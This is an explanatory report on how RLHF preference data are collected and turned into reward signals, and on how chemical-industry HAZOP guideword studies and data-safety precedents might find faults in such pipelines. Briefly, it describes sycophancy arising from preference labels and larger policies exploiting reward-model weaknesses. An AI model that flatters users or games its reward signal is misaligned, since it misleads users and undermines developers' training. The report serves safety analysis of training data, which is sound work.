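# Systematic hazard analysis of human preference data pipelines

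## How human preferences become training data

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human judgements of which response is better. A person reads a question and two candidate answers and marks the better one. The developer collects many thousands of these judgements and adjusts the model so that it produces more answers like those people chose. This technique is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The preference pipeline is the series of steps from choosing the questions to passing the combined judgements to training. A hazard in that pipeline is a condition of the data that can lead to harmful behaviour in the model, and hazard analysis is the systematic search for such conditions.

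A language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, points out that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. RLHF fills this gap with human judgment, because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually tell a good answer from a bad one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert says a core reason the method works is that judging an answer is far easier than writing one. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert adds that developers turn to preferences where there is no right answer to check against, such as which of two poems is better.

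### From a prompt to a preference label

Suppose a user types the prompt, "My landlord has not fixed the heating for three weeks. Can I stop paying rent?" InstructGPT is the easiest example for following what happens next, because Ouyang and colleagues described their pipeline in unusual detail. Lambert calls the collection of human data one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developer has released both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

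The developer first chooses the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from customers who were trying out earlier models on a public test page, where a notice warned them that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The team removed near-duplicates, capped each user at 200 prompts and filtered out personal details. There were too few suitable prompts to train the first models, so the annotators (the people who judge responses for training) wrote some themselves. The resulting dataset was over 96% English.

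The model then answers the prompt more than once. The answers differ because the model draws each word at random from a range of likely words. Suppose response A explains that withholding rent can lead to eviction in many places and suggests writing to the landlord first, while response B tells the tenant that they are completely in the right and should stop paying. Many pipelines show the annotator two responses at a time. Ouyang and colleagues showed between four and nine and asked for a ranking, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The responses should come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models write differently and, according to Lambert, labels on a closely related model's responses work better in training.

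An annotator picks response A or B, and the record of that choice is a preference label. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 40 contractors, whom it selected with a screening test, trained, gave written instructions and answered questions for in a shared chat room. The contractors had to infer what the user wanted and skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were what Ouyang and colleagues said they really cared about.

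The form of the question also affects the data. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. An early Anthropic interface used eight points, which forces a choice because there is no midpoint. Developers commonly reduce the answer to "A" or "B" before training, so a narrow preference counts the same as an overwhelming one. The label is also only relative, so if both responses give bad legal advice, the annotator can only mark the less bad one.

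Developers then check and combine the labels. One check is to measure how often annotators agree, which was 72.6% of the time for InstructGPT. Developers also reject some labels. Lambert describes a fairly small contract with a data vendor, worth about $500,000, in which labels arrive in weekly batches over six weeks and the developer expects to reject a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Aggregation, which combines several people's labels into one training signal, can be as simple as pooling all the remaining labels. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the standard procedure this way, as training one reward model on the pairwise preferences of many crowdworkers. If two annotators disagree about the tenant's question, the pool contains two opposite labels.

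### From labels to a reward model

A reward model is a second model, trained on preference labels to give any response a score. Annotators never supply scores, only choices, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, that an annotator will choose A. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%.

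Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the labels in the pool as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. With the scores above, the penalty is about 0.31 for a label choosing A and 1.31 for a label choosing B, so a surprising label changes the scores much more than an expected one. If 73 of 100 annotators chose A and 27 chose B, these opposing effects balance when A's score is almost exactly 1 higher than B's.

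The reward model is therefore trained to predict how often people choose a response, and the formula doesn't include their reasons. If 73 of the 100 had chosen B because it took the tenant's side, B would still have scored higher by the same margin. This is one way that training can lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user even when that makes its answers less accurate.

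Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of annotators in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The second figure is close to the rate at which annotators agreed with one another, so a reward model could predict the choices of a new annotator from the same workforce about as well as another annotator could. The test did not show whether the models could predict anyone else's preferences, and Ouyang and colleagues said that their procedure aligned the language model with a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers.

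### Training the policy

The language model that the developer wants to improve goes by the name of policy. It receives fresh prompts, writes responses, and gets a score for each from the reward model, with no annotator present. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts for this stage. The training procedure then shifts the policy towards responses that score well, subject to a limit:

maximise: expected reward − β × divergence from the starting model

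The divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities for different responses have moved from those of the model that entered this stage. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point and the less reward it gains. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

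The same paper gives the exact solution to this trade-off, which shows how much a faulty score can matter. At the optimum, a one-point advantage in score multiplies a response's odds over its rival by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. If annotators' habits have wrongly given response B one point too many, a policy under a weak penalty would almost never produce A instead of B unless A had been far more likely to begin with. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so these figures indicate the direction of the effect but don't predict its size.

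Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation, which removes the need for a separate reward model. It expresses a response's reward by comparing the probability the policy gives it with the probability the starting model gives it. The developer can then fit the policy directly to the preference labels, using a loss of the same form as the one used to train a reward model. The method uses the same labels and makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption about them.

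### Four sources of feedback

The InstructGPT project paid contractors to compare answers. Paying annotators lets a developer control who judges and what instructions they follow, but it is expensive, and the annotator is rarely the person who asked the question. Someone paid to judge the two answers to the tenant's question doesn't live in the cold flat and may know nothing about rent law.

Users of a deployed product are a second source of preference data. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses to the same query and asks which is better, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) argues that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but that they are given no reason to judge carefully. A platform also cannot check their attention in the usual way, by inserting test questions with known answers, because the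 conversations are the users' own. The paper proposes drawing the two responses from models of different strength. An attentive user should favour the stronger model more often than chance, while a careless one will choose each model about equally often, so the developer can estimate each user's attentiveness and drop the labels of careless users. In its simplest version, the estimate assumes that the stronger model wins equally often for everyone, so a careful user with unusual needs could look careless.

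AI models can also judge responses. The developer gives a language model the prompt, the responses and perhaps a rubric (a written list of criteria), and the model returns a score or a ranking. Such a judge is often called a generative reward model because it writes out its reasoning before it scores.

For some tasks, though not for the tenant's question, a program can check the response and assign the reward without a judge. It can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, run tests on code, or confirm that every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g.

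### How much weight human preferences still carry

Laboratory documents from the past year describe checkable tasks as central to this stage of training. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), a November study of a model from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage. Human judgement still enters at that stage, but experts now provide it by writing the tasks instead of choosing between two answers.

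Developers still use preference comparisons mainly for tasks where answers can't be reliably checked. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports one large round of training on verifiable rewards across all available kinds of task, after which the developer trains specialised "teacher" models and merges their skills into the final model. The chat teacher goes through several rounds of RLHF with an AI judge. The teacher for instruction-following and factual accuracy also gets some RLHF data, to keep its answers helpful and in line with human preferences while it trains on narrower tasks.

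The AI judges in these recipes are themselves trained partly on human preferences. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trains its judge on the human-annotated comparisons in HelpSteer3, along with part of a public set of 140,000 human preferences from the Arena comparison website and some synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses that mixture for its RLHF stage, where an AI judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt. Its predecessor, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), trains a more conventional reward model on 82,000 pairs, combining human-annotated collections of about 10,000 and 40,000 with pairs the developers generated with language models.

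The Chinese developer DeepSeek has gone further. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company uses simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify and has dropped conventional reward models for the rest. Instead, the policy acts as judge, using rubrics, and needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Anthropic discloses less. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection among the jobs of its paid workers but gives no figure. Lambert considers the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models unknown.

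This evidence suggests that human preferences now supply a smaller part of the training signal than they did for InstructGPT, though nobody outside the laboratories knows how small. Errors in them can still matter just as much. When a few tens of thousands of human labels train a judge that then scores every response in the RLHF stage, a consistent fault in the labels can affect every score. A smaller set also has fewer good labels to offset a bad batch.

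Developers have tended to learn of faults in this process through training. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling all the comparisons into one dataset made their reward model overfit after a single pass, because comparisons from the same ranking are so alike. NVIDIA's engineers observed that larger policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that substantial failures remain even with judges that reason. By that point the developer has already paid for the labels and computing time, and a fault that goes unnoticed during training may reach users. Chemical engineers, who cannot safely find a plant's faults by running it, use guideword studies, in which a team applies words such as NO, MORE and REVERSE to each step of a process and asks what would follow. Can a structured search of this kind find the faults in a preference pipeline before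 training begins?

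## How a guideword hazard study works

A guideword study, formally called a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), is a series of meetings in which a small team works through a process one part at a time. The team first states what a part should do, then combines the guidewords with properties of that part, such as flow or temperature, to suggest ways it could go wrong. For each possible failure, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and whether existing safeguards would prevent the harm. "Operability" covers problems that injure nobody but stop the process or spoil its product.

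Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company, developed the method in the 1960s. According to *HAZOP*, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS online safety guidance, ICI had concluded that the quality of its design reviews depended too heavily on who took part. According to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, a production manager named Ken Gee borrowed "critical examination", a technique ICI used to question management decisions, and spent three days a week for four months applying it to the design of a new phenol plant. *Risk Assessment* (Haugen and Rausand) dates the method's beginnings to 1963, while *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) gives 1964. ICI tried out the finished version on a boiler plant in 1968.

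The first paper on the method was published in 1974. That year an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people, and the method then spread through the industry. The Chemical Industries Association published a guide in 1977, which Lihou (1990) traces to a report by two ICI engineers, Knowlton and Shipley. The current international standard is IEC 61882, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), from the International Electrotechnical Commission. This second edition replaced one from 2001.

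### The terms, on a fuel line

ASEMS illustrates the method with a tanker that pumps fuel oil through a flexible hose to another ship at sea. The node, the part under study, consists of the hose connections, the pump, a filter and some hand-operated valves. Its design intent is to move fuel from the tanker to the ship's tank at 500 litres a minute, with the pressure at the pump outlet no more than 3 bar above atmospheric. Flow and pressure are parameters, the properties of the node that can vary. A deviation is a departure from the intent, such as fuel flowing backwards. A safeguard is anything already in place that prevents a deviation, detects it or limits its effects. IEC calls a node a "part", a parameter a "property" and a safeguard a "control".

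A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, in this case a large quantity of flammable fuel close to people and the sea. It exists even when the transfer goes perfectly, whereas a deviation occurs only when something departs from the intent.

A failure mode is a way in which a component can fail, such as a valve sticking open or a pump casing cracking. A deviation can occur without any component failing. For example, fuel can flow backwards because an operator has disconnected the hose without closing a valve, even though every component works as its maker intended.

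People also confuse deviations with their causes and consequences. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, gives the example of a maintenance step in which someone replaces a gasket. Applying OTHER THAN to this step suggests a gasket of the wrong specification, but novices tend to write "leak", which is a consequence of fitting the wrong gasket. Another of Primatech's examples involves a check valve, which lets fluid through in only one direction. Someone installs it backwards. If the node is the maintenance step, the backwards valve is the deviation and poor maintenance is its cause. But if the node is the pipe, the deviation is NO flow, and the backwards valve is a cause of it. The team therefore has to keep in mind which node it is discussing.

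Finally, a safeguard has to exist already, so a valve that the team recommends today becomes a safeguard only after someone installs it. Haugen and Rausand distinguish safeguards that detect a deviation, compensate for it, prevent it, stop it from escalating, or relieve the process of its effects. For example, an alarm detects an overfull vessel, while a control system compensates by reducing the feed. The IEC cautions that a control may not have the effect people assume.

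### The eleven guidewords

IEC lists seven basic guidewords and four more for time and order. The examples below apply them to the fuel transfer.

| Guideword | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NO | Complete negation of the intent | No fuel flows |
| MORE | Quantitative increase | Fuel flows faster than 500 litres a minute |
| LESS | Quantitative decrease | A partly blocked filter slows the flow |
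| AS WELL AS | The intent plus something extra | Water enters the tank with the fuel |
| PART OF | Only some of the intent | The fuel arrives without a required additive |
| REVERSE | Logical opposite of the intent | Fuel flows back out of the ship's tank |
| OTHER THAN | Complete substitution | The tanker delivers a different liquid |
| EARLY | Too soon by the clock | Pumping starts an hour ahead of schedule |
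| LATE | Too late by the clock | Pumping stops ten minutes late |
| BEFORE | Too soon in the sequence | The operator starts the pump before connecting the hose |
| AFTER | Too late in the sequence | The operator closes the valve after disconnecting the hose |

MORE and LESS describe a change in amount, while AS WELL AS and PART OF describe a change in what is present. EARLY and LATE refer to clock time, and BEFORE and AFTER refer to the order of steps, so an operator can do every step in the right order and still be late.

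The guidewords overlap. Closing the valve after disconnecting the hose can make fuel flow backwards, so a team could find the same spill through AFTER or REVERSE. Crawley observes that studies find some problems twice and others only once, and suggests a simple calculation. If a team has an 80% chance of noticing a problem at each of two prompts, and the chances are independent, it misses the problem 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The true figure is probably higher, because the same people answer both prompts and have the same gaps in their knowledge.

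Some combinations, such as NO temperature, make no sense, and the leader usually removes them beforehand. In Crawley's matrix for the pipework and oil circulation on a drilling rig, about 40 of the 105 combinations of 15 parameters and seven guidewords remain. Other combinations need interpretation. For example, Primatech suggests reading AS WELL AS flow as the question "What else can happen as flow is occurring?" One answer is a chemical reaction that blocks the pipe.

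### From the drawing to the record

The manager responsible for the project starts the study and appoints a leader. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British printing of the standard's first edition, recommends a team of at least four people and rarely more than seven. The leader should not have close ties to the design. A recorder writes down what the team finds, a designer explains how the system should respond, and a user explains how people will actually operate it. Specialists and maintenance staff join when the team needs them. Crawley advises leaders not to identify a problem for the team, even one the leader has seen before, because people who are handed the answers lose motivation. In his experience, fatigue can set in within five minutes, and the leader should then stop, even in the middle of a node. Haugen and Rausand limit each session to two hours.

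Next, someone who knows the design divides it into nodes, each small enough for the team to state its intent. Complex or dangerous systems need smaller nodes. There is no single correct division. Primatech expects different divisions to produce equivalent results but acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated this empirically.

The team then agrees on the design intent of the first node. This step matters because every deviation is a departure from the stated intent. The team needs an accurate and complete description of the system. According to BSI, the best time for a study is just before the developer freezes the design, when there is enough detail to answer the team's questions. The leader should confirm that the stated intent is correct, but IEC places formal verification of the intent outside the study, so a team can examine a process thoroughly against the wrong goal.

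Once the intent is agreed, the leader picks a parameter and a guideword, and the team decides whether the combination describes something that could really happen. If so, the team works backwards to possible causes and forwards to consequences, then looks for safeguards. BSI requires the recorder to write down every hazard and its causes even if safeguards already exist, so that later readers can see what depends on them. The team repeats this for each guideword, then moves on to the next parameter. It can instead apply one guideword to every parameter before moving on to the next guideword, which in principle gives the same results.

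For REVERSE flow in the fuel line, ASEMS provides this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Hose connections from the tanker to the ship's tank, with the pump, filter and valves |
| Design intent | Transfer fuel from the tanker to the ship's tank with the installed pump |
| Guideword and parameter | REVERSE + flow |
| Deviation | Fuel flows backwards |
| Cause | Siphoning when the operator disconnects the hose at the ship |
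| Consequences | (1) Fuel spills on the ship and perhaps into the sea, with a risk of fire; (2) fuel splashes the operator |
| Safeguards | (1) The operator closes a manual valve before disconnecting; (2) the operator wears gloves and goggles |
| Recommendation | Install a non-return valve in the line to the ship's tank |

Both safeguards depend on the operator. The gloves and goggles limit injury but don't keep fuel off the deck, so avoiding a spill during an ordinary disconnection relies solely on the operator's memory. A non-return valve, also called a check valve, would block the backward flow even if the operator forgot.

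A working record would also include a reference number and the name of the person responsible for the recommendation. The team usually has no authority to change the design. BSI advises the project manager to consider calling the team back after the designers have added a significant change to the documents and before anyone carries it out, so that the team can check that the change introduces no new problem.

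The recorder can document every combination or only those that revealed a problem. Full records are cumbersome, but they show an auditor that the team considered LATE and found nothing. With shorter records, the auditor cannot tell whether the team considered LATE at all, and a future team may repeat the work.

### The same spill through other methods

A checklist for the fuel transfer might include the question "Is there a non-return valve in the line to the ship's tank?" Anyone can answer it in seconds, and it will identify every ship where the valve is missing. But it is on the list only because someone already knew about backflow, perhaps from an earlier spill. Guideword studies can supply such questions. For NO flow, for example, ASEMS recommends giving the operator a checklist of valve positions for each stage of the delivery.

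Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with a component. An analyst might suppose that the ship's manual valve leaks when closed, then trace the effects forward to fuel on the deck. BSI describes this as a one-way investigation from cause to consequence, whereas a guideword study begins with a deviation and works both back to its causes and forward to its consequences. An FMEA confined to equipment could miss the spill in the ASEMS record, where the valve works but the operator has left it open.

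An FMEA has the advantage when the fault lies inside a component. Crawley describes a non-return valve on the drain of a refrigeration system that kept air out, as intended, but had a spring so stiff that oil couldn't push it open to drain. The guideword study missed this because the symbol on the drawing didn't show the type of valve. He suggests adding an FMEA for critical equipment, and the valve that ASEMS recommends for the fuel line would be a reasonable candidate.

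In a structured what-if study (SWIFT), a team examines a whole system or subsystem by asking questions under broad headings such as operating errors, loss of integrity and emergencies. Someone might ask, "What if the operator disconnects the hose with the valve open?" ASEMS's *SWIFT* applies the method to the same fuel transfer, with questions about what would happen in a heavy sea, if the operator connected the hose to the wrong tank, or if cold weather cracked the pump casing. It leaves out backflow, while the guideword example leaves out the cracked casing. Both are short teaching examples, so they can't settle which method finds more, but they illustrate a difference that ASEMS points out. SWIFT is faster because the team doesn't work through deviations one by one, which is repetitive, but it has no formal structure that a reviewer could use to spot a missing question.

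Fault tree analysis starts from the accident. The analyst writes "fuel spills on the deck during disconnection" at the top and works down through the conditions that would produce it. Once the ship has a non-return valve, a spill by this route requires the operator to leave the manual valve open and the non-return valve to fail as well. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first happens in 1 of every 100 transfers and the second in 1 of every 1,000. If they are independent, the spill occurs once in 100,000 transfers:

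P(spill) = 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

A guideword study normally examines deviations one at a time and gives no probabilities, so BSI recommends a fault tree for analysing combinations of deviations or estimating how likely they are. But the analyst has to know which accident to put at the top of the tree, and a guideword study is one way to identify it.

### Prompting thought and prompting recall

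A person can answer "Is there a non-return valve?" from memory or by looking it up. REVERSE flow requires the team to picture fuel moving the wrong way and work out what could push or pull it, which may lead to a cause that nobody in the room has met before. Because the guideword isn't specific to fuel or ships, it can be used on a new process with few recorded accidents, but the team has to supply all the knowledge.

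Crawley describes an investigation into the collapse of a water tank on an offshore platform. The investigators had rejected every explanation they tested, so they ran a guideword study on the drawings of the tanks and their shared vent. At one guideword, a team member reasoned aloud that the slope of the vent line might hold up liquid, that this could create a vacuum, and that the tank would then collapse. Trapped water had sealed the vent. It helped that the team knew a tank had failed, and Crawley doubts that an ordinary study would have found the fault beforehand.

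He also describes how studies become mechanical. By the 1980s, many leaders had only a few days' exposure to the method and recited guidewords and parameters in a staccato manner without stimulating discussion. They applied every word to every parameter, even when the combination was meaningless, and teams grew so used to this that they objected when a leader left out a combination for good reason. Such a team can complete the record without identifying anything it didn't already know.

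A study can also start to go wrong before the meeting. Primatech finds that teams often take their parameters from a standard list instead of working them out from the node's design intent, and are then likely to miss any aspect of the intent that the list leaves out. IEC rejects the term "checklist HAZOP". Lists can still be useful as a second pass. For SWIFT, ASEMS advises the leader to hold back the checklist until the team has run out of its own ideas, so that it doesn't become a "cheat sheet". For guideword studies, Crawley recommends turning the combination of guideword and parameter into a question about the actual plant. The leader asks what would happen if a particular pump tripped, and then what else could stop the flow, instead of just announcing "no flow".

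Even the standard's examples can mislead a team that copies them. BSI interprets the guidewords for data flows in programmable electronic systems and describes REVERSE as "normally not relevant" there. A team that applied this to a preference pipeline would skip REVERSE and might never ask what happens if the software swaps responses A and B before it saves the annotator's choice.

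## What guideword studies have found in other data

Nobody appears to have published a guideword study of a preference pipeline. The nearest precedents come from engineers who study hazards in the data used by cars, hospitals, aircraft and robots. Most of these studies offer a method and an example. One group, which studied test images for computer vision, also ran an experiment to see whether the hazards on its list cause errors.

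### Nine experts and 947 entries

Computer vision programs extract information from images, such as the distance to the car in front. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) starts from the familiar complaint that programs that score well on public benchmarks often do badly in the real world. Researchers rarely examined the benchmark images themselves, and no collection of images can cover everything. Even a greyscale picture of 640 by 480 pixels can take about 10^739,811 different forms. The group therefore wanted a list of difficult situations that a good test set should contain. They preferred a guideword study to FMEA or fault trees because it suits systems that analysts know little about at first, and because the guidewords prompt ideas.

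Zendel and colleagues had no equivalent of a chemical plant's drawings to start from, so they drew up their own model of computer vision as a flow of information. The scene contains all the information the program needs. Light carries part of it through air or water, bouncing off objects on the way, to a camera that turns it into numbers for an algorithm to interpret. Information can be lost or distorted at every step, and the group defined a hazard as any circumstance that causes this. They divided the process into seven nodes: the light sources, the medium, individual objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They filed each hazard under the node where it first arose, even if it only became visible in the final output.

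The seven nodes had 52 parameters in total. The group used the seven basic guidewords and added ten entries for time and space, such as CLOSE / REMOTE and SPATIAL PERIODIC (repeating in a regular pattern). This made 52 × 17 = 884 combinations of parameter and guideword. According to a short account by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine computer vision experts spent a year on them. At least three of the paper's authors worked on each node in parallel and then compared results. Compared with the usual meeting, where everybody hears the same discussion, this makes it more likely that someone who knows about a problem will consider it.

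They ended up with 947 entries. Some combinations meant nothing (CLOSE doesn't apply to a camera's electronics), but others had several meanings. These are five of the entries, slightly simplified:

| Node and parameter | Guideword | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | MORE | The light is stronger than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Object, texture | NO | The surface is uniform | The program finds no reliable match between two views |
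| Objects, reflectance | CLOSE | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The program takes the mirrored scene for a real one |
| Objects, positions | SPATIAL PERIODIC | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | The program confuses one object with another |
| Camera electronics, exposure | LESS | The exposure is too short | Details are lost in the dark |

A vision researcher would probably have listed overexposure without any help. The regular pattern, such as a row of identical fence posts, better shows the method's value, because it can cause problems even when nothing is wrong with any of the objects, the light or the camera.

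### An audit of three test sets

The group tested the list on stereo vision, in which a program compares images from two side-by-side cameras. The program matches each point in the left image to the same point in the right one and calculates distance from the offset between them. Six experts, some of them new to the list, reviewed its 947 entries. They dropped 552 that didn't apply to stereo vision and set aside 106 that nobody could judge from the images alone, leaving 289. They then searched three well-known test sets for at least one example of each remaining entry.

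| Test set | Scenes | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | Indoor | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | Indoor | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | Roads | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Even KITTI, the best of the three, contained only about a quarter of the relevant hazards. Most of the hazards the experts found involved overexposure, underexposure, blank surfaces or one object hiding another. Many effects of the medium, the sensor and several interacting light sources were missing from all three sets. The table also suggests that size is a poor substitute for planning, since KITTI has more than eight times as many image pairs as Middlebury 2014 but only a third more hazards.

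### Whether the listed hazards cause errors

A situation that looks difficult to an expert may not be difficult for a program, so Zendel and colleagues tested whether programs made more errors where hazards appeared. They outlined the part of each image that contained a hazard and ran six stereo programs on the three sets. They counted a point as wrong if the program's offset differed from the true one by more than two pixels. They then divided the error rate inside the outlines by the error rate for the whole image, so a ratio of 1.5 means the error rate was 50% higher inside the outlines than in the image as a whole.

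| Program | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.17 |
| Census | 1.83 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| SGBM | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.84 |
| Cost-volume filtering | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.29 |
| PatchMatch | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| Cross-scale aggregation | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.05 |

All 18 ratios are above 1, and they average about 1.6. The group also placed boxes of the same size at random positions in the images. Error rates in the random boxes were close to those for the whole image, so the extra errors didn't come from looking at small patches.

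The KITTI figures are the least reliable. KITTI's true distances come from a laser scanner, and many of the things that interfere with a camera, such as reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials, also interfere with the laser. Only 37% of the points inside the outlines had a true distance to compare with, versus 46% overall.

The experiment is good evidence that the listed hazards lower performance, but much weaker evidence that the guidewords helped find them. Experts in stereo vision know what gives stereo programs trouble, and they might have circled the same places if asked to mark the hard parts of each picture. Testing this would have required a second team of equal skill that searched for a year without guidewords, which the group did not have.

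The experiment also could not show that the list was complete, because it tested only hazards already on it. The 2015 paper calls the checklist exhaustive in one place but says elsewhere that it is not final and will grow with experience. By 2023, one group of engineers put it at 1,469 entries, about 55% more than the original. Some of the additions may be finer divisions of old entries, but the original list was evidently incomplete even after a year of work by nine experts.

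Later work made the list more useful but did not establish how much the guidewords contributed to it. For *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), Zendel, Honauer and colleagues surveyed 28 stereo datasets from two decades and applied an improved checklist to five of them. They also ran nine newer programs, which tended to have difficulty with the images that contained hazards, and published a list of test cases that no dataset covered at the time. Zendel's doctoral thesis, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (2023), reports a statistically significant drop in performance in the hazardous areas. It also describes WildDash, a set of road scenes built around the hazards on the list. A classifier sped up image selection for its successor, WildDash 2, by searching for images that contained hazards.

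A preference team could use a hazard list as Zendel and colleagues did, even though a vision test set should contain many hazards and a chatbot developer wants to keep them out of the training labels. For example, if flattery is on the list, the team can check whether its test comparisons include any pair in which the flattering answer is the worse one.

### Guidewords for data of any kind

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network of safety engineers, has published guidance on data since 2014. Its working group believes that engineers have long analysed hardware and software for safety while neglecting the data that pass through them. Under the guidance, engineers analyse properties that data should have, instead of the flows and pressures of a chemical plant. A hazard typically arises when the data lose one of these properties, and what counts as a loss depends on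 how the data are used. A week-old map, for example, may be recent enough for a hiker but too old for a pilot.

SCSC (2025) pairs each of 23 properties with its own guidewords. Six of the pairings are:

| Property | What it requires | Guidewords |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The data are correct, true and unaltered | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, multiple |
| Completeness | Nothing is missing | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, multiple, insufficient |
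| Fidelity | The data match the real thing they model | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, multiple, too early, too late |
| Traceability | Someone can follow the data back to their source | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, multiple, too early, too late, loss of sequence |
| Timeliness | The data are as recent as the use requires | Loss, partial loss |
| "Goldilocks" | There is neither too much nor too little | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, too early, too late, too much, too little, spurious |

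SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), the current edition, keeps these properties and adds a 24th, clarity, which covers cases where data exist but the people who need them can't see or find them. Its plans include further work on large language models.

The guideword "partial loss of completeness" might prompt a hospital team to consider what happens if only some of the test results from an outside clinic arrive. This fault occurred in England's Covid-19 programme in 2020, when an Excel file cut off imported test results after 65,536 records without warning. "Incorrect fidelity" covers data that describe the world wrongly. On a Qantas flight in 2014, for example, default settings recorded children as adults, so the crew had the wrong weight and balance for the aircraft.

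The SCSC's guidewords unfortunately omit REVERSE. In 2008 a LOT airliner had to return to Heathrow after someone entered E instead of W into its flight management system and the crew lost their instruments. A team could find this error through "incorrect integrity", but only if it thought of the opposite value without being prompted. The error is also a counterexample to BSI's advice on REVERSE and data flows.

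The guidance describes 38 such incidents and names the properties that failed in each. The incidents show that the vocabulary can describe real accidents, but the engineers who classified them already knew what had gone wrong. A footnote gives more telling evidence from a 2020 study, in which a team used these guidewords and the facilitator realised that the team had missed several failure modes. One was overload. Another was what would happen if the system correctly detected bad data but went on rejecting it for a long time.

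The SCSC illustrates overload with a data link that connected several safety-critical systems. A faulty transmitter filled the link with random noise. The receivers checked every message for errors, but their designers had planned for only occasional errors, and several garbled messages a second passed the checks by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the checks accept one garbled message in 100,000. At one garbled message a day, one gets through about every 270 years, but at 300,000 a second, three get through every second. The checks reject the same share of garbled messages in both cases, so a team that notes only that the checks exist will miss the problem.

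Both omissions matter for preference data. Developers reject labels that fail their quality checks, and a team could easily record "bad labels rejected" as a safeguard and stop there. The team should also ask how many bad labels pass the checks when a whole batch is poor, and whose judgements remain after months of rejection. The guidewords alone didn't prompt the 2020 team to ask the equivalent questions, though the guidance now treats quantity as a separate property.

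The SCSC also asks teams to rate how likely a data error is to lead to an accident. Teams give separate likelihood ratings based on how directly the data could cause an accident, how heavily the system depends on the data, and how easily someone could prevent, detect or correct the error. The lowest rating becomes the overall likelihood, so a single good safeguard already in place can bring it down.

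### Labels as a node

Neither the vision list nor the SCSC's tables cover labelling in any detail. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) comes closer. Its method, HILLS, is for machines that contain a learned component, and its example is an underwater robot that has to steer into a dock, using a neural network to find the dock in camera images.

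The researchers thought a robot that steers using a neural network was too complex for a single study, so they ran one at each of three levels. The top level covers the working robot, including its hardware and the flow of data from the camera. The middle level covers how the network is made, from data collection and labelling to deployment, and the bottom level covers the network's internal layers. A fault at either of the lower two levels can't cause damage directly, so they call it a latent hazard. For example, a mislabelled picture can cause harm only when the robot steers using what the network learned from it.

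Labelling is a separate node on the middle level, and the published extract gives two deviations for it. "Wrong label" means that a person made a mistake, while "incapable label" means that the data were too incomplete for anyone to label. Both lead to poor predictions. The remedies for both are a sanity check of the labels against the truth and a minimum accuracy for objects that matter to safety.

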